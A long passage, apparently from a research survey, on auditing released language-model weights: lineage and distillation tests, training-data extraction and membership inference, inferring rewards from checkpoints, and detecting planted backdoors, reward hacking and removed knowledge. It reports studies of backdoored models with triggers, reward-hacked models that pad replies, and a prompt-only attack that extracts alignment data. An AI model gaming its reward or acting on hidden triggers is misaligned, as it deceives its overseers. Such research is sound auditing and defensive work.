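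Shuffled copies can't supply the missing comparison, because shuffling a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation, and every copy of Pangu would be exactly as similar to Qwen by this measure as Pangu itself is. A test that matches individual units would be far more informative, and outside researchers could run one because both models are public. A match would be strong evidence against Huawei's account, but finding no match would be harder to interpret. Huawei reports training on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times the further training that turned Llama 2 into Llemma, and that much training might erase more of the original pattern.

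### Copying through outputs

A developer can also copy a model without touching its weights, through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the student starts from its own random weights, the null hypothesis of Zhu and colleagues is true and their first test should detect no link, however much the student learned. The replacement blocks in Vicuna did leave a trace, but each was trained on the inputs and outputs of one particular block. A developer who distils a closed model sees only its text, and training on that text does little to make the student's hidden units match the teacher's.

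In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, and said they had focused on skills such as coding, tool use and computer use. Citing records from its own service, it said that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts and that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Kimi's weights do not contain these records, and outsiders cannot compare Kimi's weights with Claude's, which Anthropic keeps private.

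Later in 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi's uneven abilities support the accusation. Kimi K3 did much worse on offensive hacking than its general scores would predict. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have seen few examples. But Kimi K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put little effort into training that skill. Neither this argument nor any weight comparison can settle whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models.

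### What outputs can add

General similarity between two models' outputs is poor evidence of copying. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. They looked instead for a more specific trace, left by the order in which the original model saw its training data.

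Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. If the original developer shuffled the examples before training, an unrelated model can reflect their order only by chance. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each example in a sample, then checks whether these probabilities rise with the example's position in the original training run. Comparing them with the probabilities from a second, unrelated model can correct for some texts being easier to predict than others.

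Kuditipudi and colleagues ran this test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or smaller. The test requires only probabilities from the suspect model, which a tester can estimate through repeated queries if the developer keeps the weights private.

A second group of tests requires only text written by the suspect model. In the more sensitive version, the tester repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. A few hundred tokens can be enough. In a version that takes less compute, the tester looks for phrases in the text that overlap with the training data, but this requires several hundred thousand tokens.

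Zhu and colleagues' weight tests use the null hypothesis that two models had separate random starts, which is true of a distilled student and its teacher. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead test the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the original training run, which is false if the suspect learned from the original's outputs. In principle, then, a student could inherit a faint trace of the order in which its teacher saw the data. The main experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues used fine-tuned models, which inherit the weights directly, so they don't show whether enough of the trace would survive distillation to be detectable.

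A company could also add a statistical watermark to the text it serves before anyone copies its model. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which models learned to produce watermarked text themselves, but the watermark did not persist through further fine-tuning.

Because Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a tester can calculate exact probabilities instead of estimating them, which makes the training-order test easier to run on that model. But the tester would also need a sample of Claude's training examples and the order in which they were used in training, and Anthropic has not published either.

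## Recovering training data from released weights

Lineage tests can identify the model a developer started from, but not the data the developer used. Researchers have tried to recover that data at several scales, from a single paragraph to the proportions of a whole corpus. They can check an answer only if they know the true data, so most of their results come from small models they trained themselves or from fully open models.

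### Single texts

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, but they also give high probabilities to clichés and boilerplate. Testers can correct for this with a reference model that did not train on the text:

score(x) = log P(x under the target model) − log P(x under the reference model)

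Suppose the target model gives a paragraph a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the reference model gives it 10⁻⁴⁶. In base-10 logarithms, the score is 6. To judge whether 6 is high, the tester needs scores for similar texts that were certainly not in the training data, and these can be hard to find. For gpt-oss, texts written after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff OpenAI gives, should qualify, but they also mention newer people and products, so a test that separates them from older texts may only be detecting their age.

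Even a fairly accurate membership test can be wrong about most of the texts it flags when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, and the test identifies half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 50 members and 495 non-members, so about nine in ten of its positive results are wrong. Researchers generally consider high-confidence membership inference impractical for large commercial models. The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids this problem by pooling weak signals from many texts, but its result applies to a whole training run, not to any one text.

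Extraction can give much stronger evidence. The tester gets the model to write out a text from its training data, usually by supplying the opening words. Anyone with the weights can calculate the probability that the model will produce a given passage, without sampling. If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. At 0.5 per token, the rate falls to about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. When a model gives a high probability to a long and unusual passage, by far the most likely explanation is that it was trained on a copy. The tester still can't tell which copy, since a famous speech, for example, could have come from a book, a news site or a student's essay.

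### Examples used in post-training

A tester who prompts a model with a text's opening words must already have that text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted post-training examples without knowing any of them beforehand. They gave models only the chat-template markers that open a user's turn, and the models wrote a question and then usually answered it. Developers usually introduce the chat template in post-training, so a model learns to associate its special markers with the examples it sees there. Closed services add the markers themselves, so the attack doesn't directly work on them.

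Barbero and colleagues ran their main experiment on OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They generated a million samples and searched for the closest match to each one among the 939,000 example conversations from one stage of the model's post-training. Comparing the texts character by character suggested that the model had memorized almost nothing. They then switched to an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a sample as memorized if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples. By their conservative estimate, character matching would have missed at least nine in ten of the memorized samples.

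One sample was a multiple-choice question on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with five options. A real training example has the same question but different wrong options. The two have an embedding similarity of 0.986 but a character-based score of only 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. Both worked solutions also contain the same error, "(12)3" instead of 12³. Shared mistakes like this are good evidence of copying, and stronger evidence than a high similarity score alone, because many public collections contain versions of the same school problems.

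The template made a modest difference. When Barbero and colleagues gave the model only the marker for the start of a document, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.857. Adding the marker for a user's turn raised it to 0.892. The model was also more likely to reproduce examples that had near-duplicates in the post-training data or resembled text from earlier training, so an outsider who collects such samples gets a skewed picture of the whole set.

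The extracted data was still useful for training. Barbero and colleagues filtered it with another model, Gemini 2.5, and used about 930,000 samples to train the smaller OLMo 2 7B. The trained model scored close to one trained on the original examples on most of eight benchmarks, and it did better on a test of school arithmetic (78% against 74%). It did much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%), probably because the extracted set contained too few examples of instruction following.

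Models can also reproduce problems from their reinforcement learning, which is more surprising because that training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to repeat the questions. Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, whose reinforcement learning problems are public, and some matched training problems word for word. They also found that the probability of some training questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ in the trained one. An outsider might therefore learn which tasks a developer rewarded, although the questions don't reveal how the developer scored the answers.

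Researchers can score the extracted samples only if the training data is public. Barbero and colleagues also ran their prompt on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which produced a question about a Python error and a problem about nested square roots. Both look like post-training examples, but Alibaba has not released the data needed to confirm this.

### Data that would have worked as well

Instead of asking a model to repeat its data, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched a public corpus for texts that would have changed the model in the same way. Their method, SELECT, requires the weights before and after fine-tuning, and some knowledge of how the developer ran the training. Let D be the weight difference, and let s(x) be the small step that the weights would take if the base model trained on text x. The score of a text is

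s(x) · D

where the dot has the same meaning as in the Rio analysis. A high score means that training on the text would move the weights towards the fine-tuned model.

Taking the highest-scoring texts tends to give many near-copies. Suppose the model has two weights and D = (2, 1). Texts A, B and C would move the weights by (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 1), so they score 2, 1.8 and 1. A and B score highest, but together they move only the first weight. A and C together move the weights by (1, 1), which is closer to the direction of D. SELECT therefore adds texts one at a time, tracking their combined step. To save computation, it uses only the model's last layer and compresses the steps into fewer numbers. It also repeats the calculation at several points on a straight line between the two sets of weights, because the best step may change as training proceeds.

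In one experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, to sort news stories into four topics. They then chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages with SELECT, labelled them using the fine-tuned model, and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. With fourteen topics, the selected passages did much worse than the real data (60% against 88%).

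They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on web documents and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on the passages SELECT chose had a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the real documents. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, SELECT's passages gave a perplexity of 2.61, but simply choosing the most predictable passages did almost as well, at 2.63.

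The selected passages resembled the real documents barely more than random passages did. For the 3B model, the distance from the real set was 1.329 for the selected set and 1.331 for a random one, and the vocabulary overlap was about 85% for both. SELECT can therefore find data that has a similar effect on a model, but that data isn't a record of what the developer used. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to rebuild a capability, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether a developer trained on private medical records.

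### The proportions of a mixture

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the overall make-up of a model's fine-tuning data, such as how much of it was code or Spanish text. Like SELECT, WARP requires the base model. It also requires labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so the tester must already know the possible categories.

WARP creates 15 artificial checkpoints by mixing the two sets of weights:

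checkpoint = (1 − α) × base + α × fine-tuned

with α rising in even steps. At each checkpoint, it measures how strongly training on each labelled sample would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and averages the results by category. Categories that made up more of the training data should push harder. A fixed formula can turn these averages into proportions. A more accurate version uses a small neural network, which the tester trains by fine-tuning the base model many times on known mixtures.

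Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two older models with roughly a hundred million weights each. For each of four text collections, they fine-tuned both models on 40 random mixtures of 5,000 examples. The "domains" in these mixtures were categories within one collection, such as news topics or review star ratings, rather than broad sources like code and web pages.

WARP's errors are given as mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true shares. If the true shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the estimates are 40%, 30% and 30%, the error is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/3 ≈ 0.067. WARP's best average error was 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2. Guessing equal shares every time, which ignores the model, gives an error of 0.154, so WARP's error on GPT-2 is only about a third lower.

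Membership inference on individual samples, a rival method, did fairly well, with an average error of 0.063 on BERT and 0.141 on GPT-2. On BERT, it beat the simplest trained version of WARP on two of the four collections. WARP was more accurate with artificial checkpoints than with real ones from the training run, so it is a useful estimator but does not reliably show the path that training took.

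Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, estimate the mixture of a model's training data without using a base model. They trained many tiny language models on different mixtures of Shakespeare, simple children's stories and Wikipedia, then trained another network to predict each model's mixture from its weights. This network treats each model as a graph, with units as points and weights as the connections between them, so reordering the units doesn't change its prediction.

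The best version had a mean absolute error of 0.119, compared with 0.144 for an earlier graph method and 0.195 for a network that took the weights as one long list. But the language models had only 90,000 to 150,000 weights, and gpt-oss-120b is roughly a million times larger. Learning to read a model that size would require training a whole population of them on known mixtures, which nobody could afford.

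Both methods also divide 100% among the categories they are given. If a developer had secretly added a fourth source to the children's stories, Shakespeare and Wikipedia, the network would still output three shares that add up to 100%.

### What gpt-oss's token embeddings reveal

Wolanowsky and colleagues' estimates got worse when they hid the weights that represent individual tokens. These weights include the token embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In gpt-oss, each row has 2,880 numbers, and the model looks up a token's row whenever that token appears in its input. In September 2025, a researcher outside OpenAI used these rows to look for traces of the training data.

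The analysis started from each row's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A token that appears in the training text also gets updates that can counteract the shrinking. A token that never appears gets none, so after T steps its row is

final row = starting row × (1 − d)ᵀ

where d is the fraction removed at each step. If d is one in 100,000, about 5% of the starting row remains after 300,000 steps.

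About 936 rows in gpt-oss have norms close to 2, while the largest norms are above 200. The rows with small norms include reserved tokens and fragments that never occur in valid text, so they probably represent tokens that never appeared in training. Among English tokens, words such as " accordingly", " code" and " description" have the largest norms. The researcher suggested that training on coding problems may have come last, or that these words received unusually large updates.

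Some tokens in Abkhaz and Chinese also have very large norms, including Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites. Their presence in the vocabulary is weak evidence of what gpt-oss was trained on, because OpenAI built the tokenizer separately and also uses its vocabulary for other models. The researcher therefore asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 Chinese tokens with large norms, four times each. A model receives such a phrase as a single token, without its individual characters, so it can translate the phrase reliably only if it learned the token in training. Claude, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer, translated all of them correctly.

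Both gpt-oss models correctly translated a phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free" on all four attempts. They also recognized the name of a Chinese military website every time. This is good evidence that these phrases were somewhere in the training data, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the websites. The models tended to do better on phrases that are more common on the code-sharing site GitHub (rank correlation 0.45). The phrases appear there both in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block.

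The norms are harder to interpret. The token for "only fine things here", a phrase from adult sites, has a norm of 212, and gpt-oss-120b translated it correctly every time. A token for a lottery phrase has a norm of 208, but none of the models translated it correctly. If the model had never seen the lottery token, weight decay should have left its norm near 2. The model may have seen it too rarely to learn its meaning, but that doesn't explain its large norm.

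A critic pointed out that many things can affect a norm, and that only controlled experiments could separate them. The weight-decay argument also assumes that OpenAI applied decay to the embeddings and did not "tie" them to the output layer (use the same table for both). A tied row would get updates even when its token never appeared, because at every step the model learns to give lower probabilities to tokens that don't come next. OpenAI reports in its model card that the embeddings and output layer together have 1.16 billion parameters. One table of 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns has about 0.58 billion, so there must be two separate tables. But OpenAI's description of pretraining doesn't give the weight-decay settings.

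### Asking a language model to read the weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tried a much more general approach in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave a network's weights to GPT-6 Astra as text and asked what the network did. In the simplest experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a small network trained to play a game. Without running any code, it identified the game as Breakout and reported 99% confidence. It also correctly identified Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway from the weights of three other networks.

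Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that these games were easy to recognize. The prompt explained what each input meant, using labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input corresponded to a square on the game's grid. A few lines of code can turn the first layer into a map of the squares that matter most, and the map for Breakout shows the player's paddle along the bottom. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model correctly identified three of the games, taking roughly an hour on each.

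Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the post mixes two kinds of experiment. The only networks Astra analysed from the raw numbers alone had 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment with a real language model, it could write Python programs to analyse the weights. These included the best-known result, in which Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Astra could also run that model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The edit stopped Qwen from getting stuck in loops, but finding it did not require knowing what data Alibaba had used. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs, but points out that some of their claims rest on only three or four correct answers.

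In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks, and set the grading rules in advance. Claude recognized three of four Atari games and answered correctly in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't inventing a purpose for any set of numbers it was given.

Claude did badly on questions about training data. Kundu trained three small language models, one each on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English, then removed the parts that handle individual characters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. Its five correct answers for the English model would have looked impressive without the other two models. In Takehi and colleagues' version of this test, Astra named the right language in all six attempts, but the two studies used different networks, so this doesn't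 show that Astra is better at the task in general.

Another of Kundu's experiments shows that a network's shape can be misleading. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and gave each one eight inputs and four outputs, so that their shape wouldn't reveal the task. That happens to be the usual shape for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with a different shape, Claude was right in all seven attempts where it mentioned the unused inputs and wrong in the other 21.

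*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found the same pattern with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small pictures in ten classes, but it also gave that answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It identified a 99.6%-accurate classifier of satellite images as one trained to recognize animals, and reported 70% confidence in that type of image.

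Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, but didn't realize that they were now the vehicles. It named the classes in their usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. But Claude correctly inferred from the statistics stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps.

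Claude's calculations from the weights were often right, but the dataset names it gave mostly came from what it already knew about popular datasets. A developer's private dataset would have no famous name to guess, so an auditor should be wary of a fluent description of one. Tools may improve the results. When Kundu gave Claude a Python session, the weights and the vocabulary, it identified which of two Gemma models had been trained to flatter users in all six attempts. Astra had failed a similar test in all four attempts when it could use only the weights.

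### Presence is easier to show than absence

When a model reproduces a long and distinctive text, an outsider can be confident that the text was in its training data. Failing to extract a text is much weaker evidence that it was absent. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of extracting a passage if the model trained on it, and a one-in-a-million chance of getting it by coincidence if the model did not. Extracting the passage then multiplies the odds that it was in the training data by 50,000, while failing to extract it multiplies those odds by only about 0.95.

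Many failures together can give a useful bound. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 documents and extracts none of them. If a fraction f of them were in the training data, and each of those had a 5% chance of being extractable, the formula for clean tests gives

0.05 × f < 3/1000, so f < 6%

with 95% confidence, if the documents are independent. The tester could then say that at most about 6% of documents like these were in the training data. But this requires knowing the 5% figure for the model in question. To measure it, the tester would need similar documents that were certainly in the training data, and developers of open-weight models rarely say which documents those are.

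OpenAI says it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. An outsider could collect published texts that such a filter should remove and try to extract them from gpt-oss. Extracting none would be consistent with the claim, but the same result would follow if OpenAI had never collected those texts, or if they appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorize them.

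Post-training makes the test harder still. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, which could make hazardous texts harder to extract than harmless ones, even if both were in the pretraining data. A tester who measured the extraction rate on ordinary biology papers might then set the bound too low. A base model from before the refusal training would help, but OpenAI did not release one. Without it, testers also cannot use SELECT and WARP, which look for the data that turned one set of weights into another. A base model alone would not let these methods test this claim, because OpenAI says it applied the filter before the base model existed.

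Extracting a single page of hazardous laboratory instructions wouldn't refute OpenAI's claim, since a filter can miss some pages. Many such pages would suggest that the filter worked poorly or that OpenAI had not applied it properly.

Knowledge tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse. These scores can't show how much the filter removed, because the fine-tuning could have added knowledge that the filter had kept out. Fine-tuning on harmless data without any biology would avoid this problem. But if the model still scored poorly on tests of dangerous biology, the cause could be a filter, a shortage of text on the subject in the original collection, or later training that suppressed the knowledge.

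## Inferring the training objective from two checkpoints

When a developer publishes both a base model and the assistant trained from it, outsiders can calculate how much post-training raised or lowered the probability of any reply. The previous section described how researchers have used such pairs to estimate the mixture of training data. Researchers may also be able to use them to infer what the developer rewarded.

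### The reward implied by two models

A model trained only to earn a high score can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over the possible replies. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives to reply y after prompt x, and let π_base(y|x) be the base model's probability for the same reply. Then

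KL(π, π_base) = Σᵧ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

This is 0 if the two models agree on every reply. Training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_base)

where β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

To find the best possible model, define

π\*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the reward for reply y, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

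r(x,y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the training objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*)

The trained model affects only the second term. KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL(π, π\*) is 0, which makes π\* the optimum. If training reached π\*, an outsider can put the two models' probabilities into the formula for r.

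The unknown Z(x) is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels out when comparing two replies. Suppose that post-training raises the probability of reply A from 0.02 to 0.08 and lowers that of reply B from 0.02 to 0.01, and that β = 0.1. Then

r(A) − r(B) = 0.1 × [ln(0.08/0.02) − ln(0.01/0.02)] = 0.1 × ln 8 ≈ 0.21

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this relationship to train models. Their method adjusts a model until its implied rewards fit people's choices between pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. They also proved that two rewards lead to the same optimal model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding ten points to every reply to a medical question would not change that model.

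### Where the formula can mislead

Outsiders rarely know β, but a wrong value changes only the scale of the rewards, not their order. In the example, the gap would be 0.02 with β = 0.01 and 2.1 with β = 1, but A would have the higher reward in both cases.

Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. If it had moved every log ratio halfway to its optimal value, the implied rewards would all be half the true ones, which again is only an error of scale. But real training moves some log ratios closer to their optimal values than others. The formula would still assign a reward to a reply that the model never produced during training, although that reply was never scored and any change in its probability is a side effect of training on other replies.

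Treating several stages of training as one can distort the inferred reward more. Developers typically fine-tune the base model on example conversations before starting reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues measure the KL penalty from this intermediate model. Suppose the example conversations raise A from 0.02 to 0.06 and lower B from 0.02 to 0.005, and reinforcement learning then raises A to 0.08 and B to 0.01. Reinforcement learning increased A by a third but doubled B, so the reward was higher for B by 0.1 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.04. An outsider with only the base and final models would calculate, as before, that the reward was higher for A by 0.21.

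The same error can arise if the published base model is not the one the developer started from. Lineage tests can't rule out an unpublished checkpoint in between. A developer could solve both problems by publishing the model from each stage.

Finally, the developer may not have used a KL penalty. Without one, the model that maximizes reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring reply. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for three replies would then produce the same model as rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0.

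### Different rewards with the same optimum

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers have known since at least 2000 that the answer is often ambiguous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour the same, so that even unlimited data can't distinguish the original reward from the changed one. One such change, potential shaping, moves reward between the steps of a task.

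Suppose a model does a coding task by writing a plan and then a program. One developer gives 1 point for a working program and 0 for a failed one. Another gives 0.4 points for the plan, then adds 0.6 if the program works or deducts 0.4 if it fails. Under both schemes, a working program earns a total of 1 point and a failed one earns 0, so the best model is the same even though only the second developer scored the plan.

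As Skalse and colleagues point out, this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended application. Someone who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour may not care whether its developer scored plans, but an auditor checking the developer's account of its training would.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine could infer what people want. They found that if nothing is known about how well an agent pursues its reward, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For instance, a model that became more polite might have had a reward for politeness and training that increased the reward, or a reward for rudeness and training that decreased it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because both are about equally simple.

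This is less worrying for language models than for people, because standard training methods are designed to make high-scoring replies more likely. But an outsider has to learn that from a source other than the weights, and knowing it doesn't show how far a particular training run fell short of that aim.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried inverse reinforcement learning on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a reward they knew, then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. The new reward classified test sentences correctly 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the original reward.

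These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The toxic and non-toxic sentences came from a labelled public dataset and served as idealized examples of the models' output before and after training. The accuracy therefore partly measures how well a simple classifier can learn to recognize toxicity. The researchers also already knew to look for toxicity.

The experiment also illustrates reward ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues compared the versions of the reward from 60 rounds of fitting and found eight that classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mostly gave non-toxic sentences high scores. The researchers regard this variety as useful because it offers several plausible readings of the original reward, but it is a limitation for an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer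 used.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models, then tried to recover each reward from the model's replies. For every prompt, they took one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and taught a separate network to pick out the trained model's reply. They used the network's scores as the recovered reward. This method needs only samples, so it would also work on a closed model if the earlier version were available.

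The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones, and both gave the higher score to the same reply in 84% to 88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the original model with the recovered rewards. GPT-4 rated the retrained models' replies above those of the models from the first round of training 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no detectable difference.

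The recovered rewards explained the change in behaviour very well, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards could explain it too. Their experiment avoided most of the problems described above because they knew the exact starting model and ran a single stage of reinforcement learning with the standard penalty. Outsiders who study a commercial release usually have neither advantage.

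Beigi and colleagues then looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features, and searched for those that were unusually strong in examples of hacking. In a model that had learned to write needlessly long replies, they found 22 such features, including ones for padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. But the search required roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, so the tester must already have some idea of what the hacking looks like.

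### Behaviour vectors in the weight difference

Instead of comparing replies, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference. They use singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts. For one weight matrix, the difference ΔW becomes

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far an input points in direction v and moves the output in direction u by σ times that amount. If σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 0.1, an input that points equally along v₁ and v₂ moves the output 30 times as far along u₁ as along u₂. The parts with the largest σ account for most of what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer and treat them as "behavioral vectors", each of which may correspond to something the model learned.

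To use these vectors for monitoring, they run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations line up with each vector. They flag any later input that falls outside this normal range. They tested this on models with planted backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the replies to prompts with the trigger, and fewer than 1% of ordinary replies. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the replies to triggered prompts, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

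The method also did fairly well on three models trained to forget something, such as the plot of Harry Potter or hazardous biology, flagging between 36% and 95% of replies about the forgotten material. Zhong and Raghunathan steered the model trained to forget biology and recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology. An outsider could use the same approach to refute a developer's claim to have removed such knowledge from a model.

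For public models, they ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 then summarized the conversations that lined up most and least strongly with each vector. Qwen had 26 vectors whose summaries mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Six of Qwen's summaries mentioned politics, often Chinese political essays, but none of OLMo's or Llama's did. All three models had vectors related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

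OLMo's post-training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of these results against it. They found Midjourney prompts in about 0.1% of the data, which fits the vectors. But political content made up 2% to 4% of the data, and no vector matched it. They suggest that training on a topic may not change a model's behaviour enough to show up in the vectors. So the lack of a vector, like a failed attempt at extraction, is poor evidence that a topic was absent from the data.

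The method also depends on which conversations the tester runs through the model. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the trigger won't appear in any summary. The monitor can still catch the trigger when somebody uses it later, but an auditor can't use the monitor to identify the trigger in advance.

### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a single subject can leave traces even when the model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models from before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in their activations over the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also added them to a model's activations to steer its output. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and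 the steered model wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with planted behaviours. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activation results did so for 39%. The traces were still readable when they compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model, so the difference also included the effects of ordinary post-training.

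Ordinary post-training left little or no trace of its own. Minder and colleagues think the strong traces are a form of overfitting, because every training example shares the same subject. When they mixed the examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the training. Commercial post-training covers a huge variety of subjects, so the 91% figure is probably weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical release. The same caution applies to the blind audits described later, many of which score methods on planted behaviours.

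### Training models to describe their own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to describe weight differences in plain words. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic whenever the prompt began with a secret code. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached would name its hidden topic when asked what it was trained on. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

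On 100 new topics, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B, while the fine-tuned models' answers without the adapter averaged 1.21. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character that was not in its training data. Someone testing the model through prompts alone would probably never see the behaviour hidden behind such a trigger.

However, the method did not transfer to other kinds of change. When Goel and colleagues used the adapter on models fine-tuned on news stories, its score fell to 1.25, whereas an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. They also trained adapters to report the three-digit code behind each trigger, and these failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Finding the trigger may be harder because a model can recognize the right code without storing it in readable form, much as a computer can check a password.

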